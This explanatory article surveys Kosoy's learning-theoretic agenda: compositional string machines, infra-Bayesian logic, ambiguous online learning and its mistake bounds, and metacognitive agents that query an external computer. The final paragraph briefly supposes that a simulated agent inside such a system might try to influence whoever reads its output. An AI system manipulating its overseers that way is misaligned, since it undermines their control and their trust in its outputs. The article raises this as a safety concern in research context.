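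The framework uses category theory, which studies things that can be joined end to end. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B joins with an arrow from B to C to make an arrow from A to C. Text is a simple case with one object, where each letter is an arrow and joining letters makes strings. In other categories, arrows represent trees or programs. A transducer has a rule for each basic arrow, and these rules determine what it does with any combination of those arrows.

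The transducer stores its output in variables. It can add to either end of a variable or discard its contents, whereas a classical transducer can only add to the end of its output.

Suppose we want to check whether a string of bits repeats with period 3:

1. The first box compares the bits in places 1, 4, 7 and so on. It has to remember only its place in the cycle and the bit it is looking for.
2. If these bits are all equal, the box passes on the whole string unchanged. Otherwise, it passes on a failure mark.
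3. The second box does the same for places 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third for places 3, 6, 9 and so on. A box that receives a failure mark passes it on.

Given 0110100, the first two boxes pass the string on. The third reads a 1 in place 3 and a 0 in place 6, so it outputs the failure mark.

For period 30, this design uses 30 boxes with at most 91 states each, or at most 2,730 in all. A single automaton would have to store the first 30 bits, which takes at least 2^30 states, or about a billion. The string-machine description grows only polynomially with the period.

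### Machines that build machines

A diagram of transducers is an arrow in a category, so a transducer can output a diagram. A box called a meta-vertex takes a diagram and some inputs and runs the diagram on them. Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, use this to recognize palindromes, which no finite automaton can do for strings of unlimited length.

Each letter has a small transducer that checks whether its input begins with that letter. If so, it removes the letter and passes on the rest, and otherwise it outputs a failure mark. A builder reads the string and, for each letter, adds the matching transducer to the front of a chain. After reading "noon", it has a chain that checks for n, o, o and n. The meta-vertex feeds "noon" into this chain, which removes every letter and leaves an empty string. For "moon", the chain checks for n, o, o and m,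 so it fails at the first letter.

Without a meta-vertex, reversing the string and comparing the two copies letter by letter does not work, because a finite-state transducer of this kind cannot line up the letters of two strings. Reading them side by side gives no more information than reading one and then the other, so the transducer can compare only the states it ends up in.

Meta-vertices come in levels. A machine with one level can run only diagrams that contain no meta-vertices, and each further level allows another layer of nesting. A version without such limits can carry out any computation, which brings back the problems that AIXI's programs have. Kosoy hopes that restricting the language in natural ways will keep it tractable.

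### Limits on growth

Even without a meta-vertex, an unrestricted transducer can double its stored output each time it reads a symbol. After thirty symbols, the output is about a billion symbols long, and a second transducer of the same kind that reads this output would produce 2^(2^30) symbols.

Cataltepe and Kosoy prevent this with filtering, which gives every arrow a size, called its degree. The degree of two arrows combined is at most the sum of their degrees. Each variable also has a multiplier, which limits how much material the transducer can add to the variable per unit of input and how many copies of other variables it can hold. To store two copies of a variable with multiplier 1, the transducer needs a variable with multiplier 2, and doubling again requires a multiplier of 4. A transducer with finitely many output states has a largest multiplier, so it can make only a fixed number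 of copies, however long its input.

The size of its output is then at most

a × (size of the input it reads) + b × (size of the largest input it only inserts) + c,

where a, b and c are fixed numbers for that transducer. An inserted input is one that the transducer can copy into its output without reading it.

Long chains of transducers can still produce extremely long outputs. If 1,000 transducers in a row each double the length of their input, the final output is about 10^301 times as long as the original input. Cataltepe and Kosoy give conditions under which the total length of the transducers' inputs stays polynomial in the number of transducers, N. The factors that multiply the length must stay below some constant, the constants added to it must grow at most polynomially, and only about log N of the transducers may multiply it. For example, if ten of the 1,000 transducers double the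 length of their input and the others leave it unchanged, the final output is only 1,024 times as long as the original input. Under these conditions, if each transducer takes time proportional to the length of its input, the whole machine runs in polynomial time.

Filtering limits running time and size, but the class of problems that the restricted machines can solve is not fully known. Cataltepe and Kosoy conjecture that finite-state string machines without a meta-vertex recognize only regular languages, the sets of strings that ordinary finite automata recognize. They prove a special case and sketch an argument for the rest, based on showing that the computation needs only constant memory. The conjecture is plausible because chains of streaming string transducers, an older kind of machine that also stores output in variables, recognize only regular languages. If it is true, these machines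 allow shorter descriptions but recognize no languages beyond the regular ones. The palindrome example shows that adding one level of meta-vertex does let them recognize more.

A prior also needs a measure of description length. The number of transducers is a poor measure because it ignores how complicated each one is. Adding up the sizes of their tables fixes this, but the total is an unreliable guide to running time once machines can build other machines. For example, a builder with a tiny table could add one doubling transducer to a chain for each symbol it reads. On a 100-symbol input, the meta-vertex would then run a chain that multiplies the length of its input by 2^100.

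Cataltepe and Kosoy suggest giving each machine a formula for how much it can enlarge its input, and combining machines by substituting one formula into another. Two doublers, each with the formula 2x, would combine into a machine with the formula 4x. This would expose the explosive chain, but it remains unclear how to extend the method to higher levels of meta-vertices.

### Planning and learning with string machines

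A machine that runs quickly on a given input can still describe a world that is hard to plan in. A string machine can represent the dial world by sending the agent's button presses to a separate automaton for each dial and checking that every automaton accepts. The description is short and uses no meta-vertex, yet finding a successful sequence of presses is PSPACE-complete. String machines therefore need further restrictions to meet Kosoy's requirement that planning be feasible.

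Cataltepe and Kosoy's results don't include a learning algorithm and cover only deterministic machines, although Kosoy has sketched a probabilistic version. Existing algorithms can learn an automaton by querying chosen strings, but the number of queries grows with the number of states, and the automaton in the period-30 example has at least a billion states. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls for an algorithm whose number of queries grows with the length of the string-machine description instead.

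A majority vote over the L-bit machines that still fit the data would make at most L mistakes, so the main obstacle is computation. Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved in the 1990s that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can predict whether a string passes the tests of many small automata at once. This holds even if the learner can first ask about any other strings. A short string machine can combine such tests, so if the assumptions are right, no efficient algorithm can learn all short string machines.

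### Infra-Bayesian logic

Infra-Bayesian logic is meant to describe hypotheses with logical statements. A predicate such as "is red" corresponds in ordinary logic to the set of red things, but in infra-Bayesian logic to an infradistribution, a generalization of a credal set, so a statement can express partial knowledge about probabilities. This suits infra-Bayesian MDPs and POMDPs, in which a state and an action determine a set of possible distributions over what happens next.

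The connectives do not follow all the rules of ordinary logic. If the result of "or" has to be convex, it must allow every mixture of the two alternatives. "The coin always lands heads or the coin always lands tails" then allows every possible bias, including a fair coin. Adding "the coin is fair" therefore causes no contradiction, even though it contradicts each alternative alone. In ordinary logic, a statement that contradicts both alternatives also contradicts the "or" statement.

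Kosoy mentions inconclusive hints that the simplest form of the logic, which combines whole statements without quantifiers such as "for all", may be more tractable than its classical counterpart. In the classical version, deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-hard. The higher-order version, which also allows statements about predicates, seems the most natural for reinforcement learning, but technical difficulties have kept Kosoy from fully defining what its formulas mean. A first-order version is fully defined but seems less natural for describing an agent's environment. If the finished language can express arbitrary POMDPs, planning in it will be PSPACE-hard, as it is for POMDPs in general.

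### Gluing models and combining tasks

Other researchers have developed ways to compose MDPs without aiming for a universal prior. In *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu (2025) treat whole MDPs as the objects of a category and study which combinations are well defined. One of their operations, the pushout, glues two models along a part they share. For example, two 100-state rooms that share a single doorway state make a model with 199 states. Zig-zag diagrams describe longer sequences of gluings, such as ten of these rooms in a row, which would have 991 states.

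Gluing adds state counts, so the result is easy to plan in if it has few states in total. But this also limits how much gluing can compress. Ten robots that move independently, each in its own room with 100 states, have 100^10, or 10^20, joint states, and gluing the rooms end to end doesn't describe that world. Bakirtzis and colleagues also use pullbacks, which combine two models by matching states that look the same in a third, simpler model. State counts can then multiply again.

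*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) replaces reward with the probability of reaching a goal without violating any constraints. For each policy, the method computes a kernel, a table that gives the probability of the policy ending at each place and time, given where and when it starts. One can predict the result of following two policies in turn by summing over the places and times at which the first might end.

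Suppose a robot leaves a room by door A with probability 0.6 and by door B with probability 0.3, and otherwise hits an obstacle. If its next policy succeeds with probability 0.9 from door A and 0.5 from door B, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.69. We can calculate this without modelling the robot's individual movements again, but the robot still has to choose which policies to follow and in what order. There are about 1.3 trillion orders in which to visit 15 goals, and finding the quickest is a form of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard.

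A hybrid approach divides the environment into a graph of small MDPs, such as rooms joined by doors. The agent uses reinforcement learning to learn how to cross each room, and a logical method then plans a route through the graph. This resembles Kosoy's time hierarchy, but the designer has to supply the graph.

Some methods combine tasks within a single world instead of combining worlds. In 2019, Benjamin van Niekerk and colleagues showed that, in a special class of MDPs, "reach something blue or reach a box" can be solved exactly from the solutions to the two tasks. "Reach a blue box" is harder because the nearest blue thing and the nearest box may be different objects, so their method only approximates the solution. Later work made such combinations exact by having the agent learn a separate value for each goal it could reach. Robotics researchers have found exact ways to divide a task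 such as "reach A, then B, and never touch C". These methods let an agent reuse what it has learned, but they don't provide a compact description of an unfamiliar world.

| Language | What it can express | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional polytope-MDPs | Non-interacting parts and a hierarchy of time scales | Polynomial in description length | No regret bound yet |
| String machines without a meta-vertex | Only regular languages, if the conjecture is right | PSPACE-hard in general | Intractable in general under cryptographic assumptions |
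| String machines with meta-vertices | Palindromes with one level, any computation with unlimited nesting | At least as hard | At least as hard |
| Infra-Bayesian logic | Partial knowledge, including infra-Bayesian MDPs and POMDPs | No efficient method known | No efficient method known |
| MDPs glued by pushouts | Tasks that share states | Easy if the total number of states is small | Standard methods work if there are few states and no traps |

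Polytope-MDPs are the only language here with both exponentially many joint states and a general guarantee of efficient planning. Kosoy wants to extend them with more operations, but the dial world shows that an extension could easily break this guarantee. If the language let one action move many parts at once and let the reward depend on all of them, planning would become PSPACE-hard, even if the parts never affected one another.

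## Learning a model one part at a time

A learner that builds a large model from small parts has to make predictions before the model is complete. For example, a program that learns to predict Python source code might learn the rules for brackets before the rules for indentation. In the meantime, it should rule out symbols that break the bracket rules and make no other predictions. Once it learns the indentation rules, it can combine the two parts by allowing only the symbols that both permit.

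A credal set is one kind of partial model, since it leaves open whatever the agent doesn't know. But an infra-Bayesian agent acts on the worst case for its reward, so the reward affects what it has to learn. For example, the efficient learner for robust bandits never learns about outcomes that the adversary doesn't use, and a different reward could lead the adversary to use different ones. In a post about *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), Kosoy writes that building a model step by step shouldn't depend so strongly on the reward. The paper defines partial models without any reward.

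### Overconfidence and underconfidence

A hypothesis h in this setting gives every instance x a set h(x) of allowed labels. One hypothesis, h*, is true. In each round, the learner sees an instance, predicts a set α of labels, and then sees one actual label y, which an adversary picks from h*(x). The prediction is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if its prediction leaves out the actual label. It makes an underconfidence mistake if its prediction includes a label that the true hypothesis forbids. If underconfidence didn't count as a mistake, the learner could avoid mistakes by always predicting every label. Kosoy doesn't require α to equal h*(x), because the adversary might never show some of the allowed labels, and then no learner could discover them.

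Sets are useful when probabilities have no clear meaning. For example, the laws of physics limit where a car can be a second from now, but within those limits the driver decides where it goes, and the driver's habits may change at any time.

Suppose cars arrive at a junction and go left, straight or right. A sign that the learner can't see bans either right turns or left turns, so the true set of allowed directions is either {left, straight} or {straight, right}.

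| Prediction | Right banned, car goes left | Right banned, car goes straight | Left banned, car goes straight | Left banned, car goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {straight} | Overconfident | Correct | Correct | Overconfident |
| {left, straight} | Correct | Correct | Underconfident | Both mistakes |
| All three | Underconfident | Underconfident | Underconfident | Underconfident |

The learner sees only where the car goes, so it may not find out that it was underconfident. If left turns are banned, every car goes straight, and a learner that keeps predicting {left, straight} will be wrong in every round without noticing. The learner should instead predict {straight} until a car turns. That turn counts as a mistake for the learner, but it reveals which hypothesis is true, so the learner makes no more mistakes. No strategy can guarantee zero mistakes.

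### The Littlestone dimension

In classical online learning, each instance has one correct label, and the worst-case number of mistakes depends on the Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in the 1980s. For hypotheses with two possible labels, *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (2026) defines this dimension using complete binary trees in which each branching point has an instance and its two branches stand for the two labels. The dimension is the largest depth of such a tree where, for every path from the root to a leaf, some hypothesis gives the labels along that path.

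Such a tree is a strategy for the adversary. Suppose a material melts at an unknown temperature, and the learner must predict whether it has melted at whole-number temperatures from 1 to 7. There are eight hypotheses, including one in which it never melts in this range. The dimension is 3. The adversary can contradict the learner's answer about 4, then its answer about 2 or 6, and then force a third mistake at an odd number.

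Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more mistakes than the dimension. It splits the remaining hypotheses into two groups by the label they give the current instance, then predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension. If the prediction is wrong, only the other group remains, and its dimension is lower than that of the two groups combined. If it were not lower, both groups would have trees of the full depth, and joining them at the current instance would make a tree deeper than the dimension allows.

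A tree of depth d needs 2^d different hypotheses, so the dimension of a finite class is at most log₂ of its size. If the dimension is infinite, the adversary can force a mistake in every round. The worst-case number of mistakes therefore either stays below a constant or equals the number of rounds.

### Trees for ambiguous predictions

Kosoy's version of the dimension uses trees whose branching points can have more than two branches and whose paths can have different lengths. The branches at a point have different labels, and one branch is the default. Each path ends at a hypothesis that allows all the labels along it. A branch on the path counts if it isn't the default, or if the hypothesis at the end of the path forbids the label of another branch from the same point. A tree's rank is the smallest number of branches that count on any path, and the ambiguous Littlestone dimension, AL, is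 the highest rank of any tree for the class.

If the learner's prediction contains all the labels at a branching point, the adversary takes the default branch. Otherwise, it takes a branch whose label the learner left out. The learner therefore makes a mistake each time the adversary takes a branch that counts. For the junction, a tree with one branching point and two branches, left and right, is enough. Each branch ends at the hypothesis that bans the other turn, so both count and the rank is 1.

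Kosoy proves that the best deterministic learner makes exactly AL(N) mistakes in N rounds in the worst case, where AL(N) is the highest rank of a tree of depth at most N. The algorithm that achieves this has to store more information than Littlestone's. The number of underconfidence mistakes made so far is unknown, so the algorithm records, for each surviving hypothesis, how many mistakes the learner would have made if that hypothesis were true.

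For a finite class, AL is at most the number of hypotheses minus one, and it can be that large. One of Kosoy's examples is equivalent to a town with 1,000 T-junctions, where a sign bans left turns at exactly one junction and drivers can turn either way at the others. The adversary starts at the first junction. As long as the learner allows both turns there, every car turns right, and each of these predictions is a mistake if the sign is at that junction. If the learner rules out left turns, a car turns left, which makes the prediction a mistake but eliminates only one of the 1,000 hypotheses. The adversary then moves to the next junction. It can force 999 mistakes this way within a million rounds, whereas in classical learning it can force at most nine with a class of 1,000 hypotheses.

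### Three growth rates

With infinitely many junctions, AL is infinite, but the learner can still do fairly well. Suppose there are N = 10,000 rounds. At each junction, the learner allows both turns for the first 100 cars. If all of them turn right, it rules out left turns there until it sees one. It makes at most 100 underconfidence mistakes, all at the junction with the sign. Each overconfidence mistake happens at a different junction that has already used up 100 rounds, so it makes fewer than 100 of these. The total is below 200, or 2√N. Kosoy's lower bound for any class with infinite AL is √N rounded down, which is 100 here.

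The growth rate for a general class also depends on L, the classical Littlestone dimension with each whole set treated as a single label. L is 1 for the junctions, because a learner that saw the full set of allowed turns after each round could allow both turns at every new junction and be wrong only once. The conference version of *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) states the result in terms of the two dimensions:

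| AL | L | Worst-case mistakes in N rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | Bounded by a constant |
| Infinite | Finite | About √N, up to logarithmic factors |
| Infinite | Infinite | Proportional to N |

No class has a growth rate between a constant and √N, such as log N, because any tree of rank N² can be used to build another of rank at least N and depth at most N². If ranks are unbounded, the adversary can therefore force N mistakes within N² rounds for any N.

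In the middle case, the number of mistakes is at most

C × p × √(L × N × log(s × N)),

where C is a universal constant. To define p and s, take all the sets that the hypotheses assign, add the set of all labels, and then add every intersection of these sets. The size of this family is s. The number p measures how many labels it takes to pin down a set in the family, meaning that any other set in the family that contains those labels must contain the whole set. If the sets are boxes in a space of many dimensions, two opposite corners are enough, so p is 2. This could describe a car whose possible positions and angles the learner predicts as separate ranges.

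The algorithm behind this bound takes a weighted vote among hypotheses. It increases a hypothesis's weight whenever the learner would have been underconfident if that hypothesis were true, and it drops a label once the hypotheses that forbid it have enough of the total weight. In the town with 1,000 junctions, if each increase is 10%, the learner stops allowing left turns at the first junction after 48 right turns. If a car then turns left, the mistake eliminates a hypothesis with more than a twelfth of the total weight. Randomizing the predictions can improve on the best deterministic learner only by a factor that doesn't depend on N.

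These results bound the number of mistakes but not the amount of computation. The voting algorithm goes through the surviving hypotheses one by one, as Hedge does. The optimal algorithm also tries every possible set of labels and computes a dimension for each outcome. Ordinary hypotheses, which give each instance one label, are a special case, so classes that contain pseudorandom functions are still intractable. An efficient learner would have to use how hypotheses are built from parts.

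### Apple tasting

Researchers had already found the same three growth rates in a problem called apple tasting. A learner sees apples one at a time and tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out whether a discarded apple was good. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter whose users never check the messages it removes.

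The missing feedback can make one of two similar-looking classes much harder to learn. If all varieties of apple are good except one, the learner can taste everything until it finds the bad variety, making only one mistake. If only one variety is good, the learner may make a mistake each time it tastes a new variety, or each time it discards the good one. The classical Littlestone dimension is 1 in both cases, but with infinitely many varieties, the second leads to about √N mistakes in N rounds. Raman and colleagues introduced the effective width, which determines how fast the number of mistakes grows.

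Kosoy translates any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the labels "good" and "rotten". For a good apple, the only allowed label is "good", while for a rotten apple both labels are allowed. Predicting only "good" corresponds to tasting, since the adversary must show "rotten" to make that prediction wrong. Predicting both labels corresponds to discarding, because the adversary can always answer "good" and reveal nothing. Kosoy proves that the best deterministic learners for the two problems make the same number of mistakes in the worst case. Translating the orchard with one good variety gives the town with infinitely many junctions.

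Kosoy also uses the translation to apply an older lower bound for apple tasting, which shows that the voting algorithm's guarantee for finite classes is close to the best possible when there are few labels.

### Predicting one label instead of a set

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies an easier task. Its hypotheses also assign sets of labels, but the learner predicts a single label and is correct if the true set contains it. Language models motivated this work, since a prompt usually has many acceptable answers. A learner in the town of T-junctions would make no mistakes, because it could always predict a right turn.

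Pour and colleagues consider three kinds of feedback. After each prediction, the learner sees one correct label, one correct label plus whether its own prediction was correct, or all the correct labels. For each kind, a version of the Littlestone dimension gives the exact worst-case number of mistakes. They credit Joshi and colleagues with the result that, even with the weakest feedback, this number is at most log₂ of the number of hypotheses.

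The learner can achieve this bound by weighting the hypotheses. Each of 1,000 hypotheses starts with a weight of 1, and the learner predicts the label allowed by the greatest total weight of hypotheses. When it sees a correct label, it discards the hypotheses that forbid that label and doubles the weight of any remaining hypothesis that forbids the label the learner predicted. The discarded hypotheses that allowed the prediction had at least as much total weight as the doubled ones had before doubling, so the total never rises above 1,000. But the true hypothesis's weight doubles with every mistake. Ten mistakes would bring it to 1,024, which is more than the total can be, so the learner makes at most nine.

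The advantage partly disappears if no hypothesis is exactly right. Pour and colleagues give an example with one instance, three labels and three hypotheses, each of which forbids a different label. They measure regret by comparing the learner's mistakes with the number of rounds in which the best hypothesis gives the wrong set. If the learner sees only one correct label per round, the adversary can show labels at random, which reveals nothing, and choose the hidden sets to work against the label the learner predicts most often. The learner's regret is then at least a ninth of the number of rounds. If the learner sees the whole set, its regret never exceeds log₂ 3 (about 1.6). Kosoy doesn't cover the case where no hypothesis is right, but reports that preliminary attempts suggest the classical methods fail there.

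One correct label can also be much less informative than the full set of correct labels when examples are drawn independently from a distribution. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some classes with at most ℓ correct labels per instance, reaching an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε examples if each comes with all its correct labels, but about 1/ε^ℓ if each comes with only one. With ℓ = 3 and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 100 examples versus a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

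Some classes are impossible to learn from single labels. In one example, every hypothesis but one allows label 1 everywhere, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the instance. The remaining hypothesis allows 2 and 3 everywhere but never 1. The full set of allowed labels for one instance shows whether label 1 is always safe, and if it isn't, label 2 is. But if the learner sees only single labels and none of them is 1, it can't tell whether label 1 is safe, and it can't predict whether 2 or 3 is safe for new instances either.

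Hanneke and colleagues found that for finitely many labels, a class is learnable from single labels if and only if the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its hypotheses are learnable from full sets. A learner would also intersect two hypotheses to combine the bracket rules with the indentation rules. A class of partial models can therefore be easy to learn from full sets even when combinations of those models are not, and a learner that sees only one correct label at a time would have to handle the combinations.

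### Kosoy's assessment

Kosoy described *Ambiguous Online Learning* as a first rigorous attempt at compositional learning theory. According to the post about the paper, unpublished results show that ambiguous online learning behaves well under some ways of decomposing a hypothesis class. But Kosoy's attempts to turn the framework into an efficient compositional algorithm "haven't produced much so far". Work on robust reinforcement learning also suggested to Kosoy that the easier version, in which the learner predicts one label, is more natural. Kosoy still considers ambiguous online learning potentially useful but is more optimistic about other approaches.

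When a commenter on the post about *Ambiguous Online Learning* asked why someone trying to align a superintelligent AI would need the paper, Kosoy replied that safety guarantees require guarantees about generalization, since otherwise nobody can know that an AI will infer the intended goal from its training data. A formal definition of human values may also need them, if a person's values are roughly the goals they provably pursue well. Kosoy conjectures that compositionality is the key missing ingredient in proving such guarantees for efficient algorithms. It is everywhere in human thinking, and some forms of it might be both general and restrictive enough to make learning fast. Kosoy started with deterministic prediction, with the true hypothesis in the class, because it is relatively easy.

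The later paper on robust bandits is closer to the single-label version. Kosoy and Pathak describe robust bandits as the bandit counterpart of Pour and colleagues' framework. But the efficient learner for robust bandits doesn't build hypotheses from parts, so it isn't the compositional algorithm Kosoy was looking for.

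## Agents that query an external computer

The learners described so far use a fixed procedure to work out what their hypotheses imply. An agent could instead decide which calculations are worth doing, and learn from their results as it learns from observations. It would then need beliefs about calculations it hasn't finished, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for such beliefs.

### Digits nobody has computed

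A short program prints the decimal digits of √2, so the 10^30th digit has a definite value. But nobody has computed it, and a sensible bettor would give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. This is computational uncertainty, or uncertainty about the output of a fully specified program that one has not had time to run. The digit's value follows from the definition of √2, and probability theory gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what one already accepts. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to know the digit without computing it.

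A bounded reasoner should be more confident about some uncomputed digits than others. The number 3^(10^30) has about 4.8 × 10^29 digits, too many to write down, but the last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1. Since 10^30 is divisible by 4, the last digit is 1. The reasoner should be able to notice this pattern in small cases and rely on it in large ones.

Kosoy and Appel proposed one formal treatment, optimal polynomial-time estimators, in 2016. Inputs come from a known distribution, and an estimator guesses some quantity that is hard to compute from them. The estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time method can reduce the mean squared error by more than an amount that shrinks towards zero. For the question "is this digit of √2 a 7?", always answering 0.1 gives an error of 0.09 if the digits behave randomly, while always answering 0 gives 0.1. An optimal estimator's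 errors have almost no correlation with anything easy to compute, because one could use a larger correlation to improve the estimator.

Kosoy and Appel proved that such estimators exist if they receive a short advice string, which may be hard to find. They also exist when one can efficiently generate solved examples. For factoring, one can do this by multiplying primes. In such cases, one can test many short programs on the examples and keep the best, but this again requires searching through programs.

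Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues also introduced in 2016, uses a market that sets prices for mathematical statements each day, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the market kept pricing "3^n ends in 1" at 0.1 when n is a multiple of 4. A trader who bought one share each time would gain 0.9 per share, so the price must eventually approach 1, even for values of n for which the statement hasn't been proved yet. If no efficient strategy can find a pattern in the digits of √2, the price of a statement like "the nth digit of √2 is 7" settles near 0.1.

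Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that satisfies this condition. It simulates a growing list of traders and searches for prices at which their combined bets cannot profit, which takes far more than polynomial time. The guarantee also gives no useful limit on how long "eventually" might be. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* lists both 2016 papers only as bonus material.

### Turing reinforcement learning

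Kosoy's alternative came out of a 2019 exchange with Abram Demski, who also studies the theory of rational agents. Demski thought that learning theory did not account for how people learn from reasoning as well as from experience. For example, people who have just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through imaginary games. Demski expected a good theory to explain this with some form of logic.

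Kosoy agreed that agents should learn this way but doubted that they needed logic. An agent will run each program for only a limited time, and Kosoy didn't expect proving theorems about the remaining programs to produce a practical method that a simpler approach couldn't match.

The simpler approach was Turing reinforcement learning. One of the agent's possible actions is to send a program to a computer, which runs it for a limited time and returns the output. The agent's prior assumes that the computer gives consistent answers, but otherwise the agent looks for regularities in the outputs as it would in any other part of its environment. It can also use programs in partial hypotheses, such as "the tide at this harbour follows program p", which describe one part of the world without specifying the rest.

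An ordinary learner must do the computation required by every hypothesis in its prior, and can avoid it only by leaving the hypothesis out. A Turing reinforcement learner can consider a hypothesis that contains a computationally demanding program and decide later whether and when to run it. Kosoy expected this to give better guarantees for the same resources but had not worked out the details.

Kosoy then described a case in which an agent benefits from thinking ahead. For example, suppose an opponent always makes the best move in a game with 10,000 positions, and the agent earns a reward for predicting each move within one second.

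| | Program P₁ | Program P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Search all continuations | Look up the move in a table |
| Length | 500 bits | 40,000 bits |
| Time per position | One minute | Almost none |

The agent can learn from relatively few games that the opponent follows P₁. With unlimited computation, a majority vote over all 500-bit programs would make at most 500 mistakes. But P₁ is too slow for the agent to use during a game. P₂ is fast enough, but the agent would have to see nearly every position to learn the table from play alone. Between games, however, it can run P₁ on all 10,000 positions in about a week. It then knows the mathematical fact that P₁ and P₂ give the same answers, so it can use P₂ to predict moves it has never seen the opponent make.

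Kosoy wanted a theorem that applies to any such pair of hypotheses, one purely mathematical and one about the world. The agent should be able to exploit the two together after enough program runs and enough observations of the world. The number of runs needed would depend on the complexity of the mathematical hypothesis, and the number of observations on the complexity of the hypothesis about the world. The long table would then require more computing time but no extra games. Kosoy thought it plausible that this could be made rigorous, but presented it as a goal for the theory, not a result.

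The agent benefits only if there is a faster program to find. If P₁ computed distant digits of √2, the agent could store the digits already computed but might find no pattern that helped with the next one. A week of preparation was also enough only because the game had so few positions. For a game with 2^100 positions, preparation would work only if the table had regularities that the agent could learn from a small sample.

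### A prior in quotation marks

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* develops this idea into the metacognitive agent. Kosoy dropped the older name because "reinforcement learning" assumes that the agent can learn its environment, which traps may prevent. The report also suggests, more speculatively, that the model might describe conscious reasoning in humans.

A metacognitive agent has beliefs about the outputs of all programs at once. Exactly one table listing an output for every program is correct, and the agent's belief is a probability distribution over possible tables, or a credal set of such distributions. For example, the hypothesis that the last digits of the powers of 3 repeat every four places is consistent with every table that has that pattern, whatever it lists for other programs.

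The agent's beliefs about the outside world can depend on the table directly, as in the tide example. But Kosoy finds it more interesting to put them all "inside quotation". The agent then stores its prior about the world as a program, which it can refer to without having worked out what the program implies. The construction has three steps:

1. Write a program that samples possible worlds from the prior. For a version of the Solomonoff prior, this program needs an oracle that reports what other programs output.
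2. Use a table of outputs as the oracle. Any table will do, correct or not, and each one produces a definite distribution over worlds.
3. Combine these distributions according to the agent's beliefs about which table is correct.

Suppose a quoted prior implies that a door is safe if program p outputs 1 and opens onto a fatal drop if p outputs 0. After running similar programs, the agent thinks p has an 80% chance of outputting 1. Going through a safe door is worth 10, falling is worth −100, and staying put is worth 0. Going through the door immediately has an expected value of −12. If the agent runs p first, it learns whether the door is safe without trying it. It can then go through only when the output is 1, which raises the expected value to 8.

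This works because all the agent's uncertainty is about a computation. If the prior still assigned the drop a 20% probability after every relevant program had finished, the expected value of opening the door would stay at −12, and the agent should leave it closed. Metacognition is meant to bring the agent closer to Bayes-optimal behaviour, which can still include taking risks.

The setting is non-realizable because a computable hypothesis that described the whole correct table would solve the halting problem. The agent therefore has to rely on partial hypotheses about programs, which credal sets are well suited to represent. But the outside world becomes easier to describe. "The world behaves like program p" is a simple hypothesis even if p is too slow for the agent ever to run, and so is "the world is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior". If the universe is computable, the agent can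 therefore describe it exactly and be uncertain only about what its description implies. It then lacks only mathematical knowledge, which it can seek through repeated experiments.

According to Kosoy, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations and then use them to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour in the outside world. Planning with traps is still NP-hard. In the formula game, the agent can quickly calculate how good any assignment is, but finding the best one remains hard. How fast the agent improves must depend on whether the calculations contain patterns it can learn.

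### Falling down the stairs in simulation

In later notes, Kosoy sketched a simplified model of how this might work. The agent starts with a prior under which it can quickly compute the probability of each observation after any history, even though finding the best policy is intractable. Any prior over a short list of small MDPs meets this condition.

For example, suppose a robot must explore a building that could have any of 1,000 floor plans, and it will break if it falls down a staircase. It first explores the floor plans in simulation, where falling does no damage. A "metalearning" algorithm looks for a simple model that captures something useful about all of them. It might find that only doors with a red sign lead to stairs. The simple model then guarantees that the other doors are safe but doesn't specify the rest of the layout. A second algorithm, for "metacontrol", uses this model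 in the real building. It explores by ordinary trial and error but avoids doors with red signs.

The agent can act before finishing the first stage, repeating the metalearning as it goes and simulating only futures that continue from what has already happened. Kosoy calls the resulting guarantee opportunistic, because it applies whenever the agent's current beliefs allow a useful simple model. The simple model replaces an intractable planning problem, and the agent learns about the physical world wherever it can do so easily. The guarantee doesn't apply if no useful model exists, as may be the case for a formula with no pattern. Kosoy's notes outline the two algorithms but don't prove a bound for either.

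### Whether programs are harmless

This approach assumes that running most programs has no irreversible harmful side effects. Without this assumption, any untested program could be a trap, and the agent would face the same problem inside its computer as outside it. Kosoy calls the assumption a reasonable approximation, and it usually is for an isolated computer that stops every program after a short time.

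Computing can still have irreversible side effects because it takes time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres while its controller computes for ten seconds, and it could hit something on the way. A metacognitive agent therefore needs either idle time or a safe default action.

Even if most programs do no serious harm, a capable agent would run so many that it could still run a harmful one. If one program in a billion did serious harm and the agent ran a million random programs per second, it would run a harmful one after about 17 minutes on average. In practice, the agent would choose programs that help it plan, and these may be riskier than random ones. They could include detailed simulations of people or other agents, and a simulated agent might try to influence whoever reads its output.

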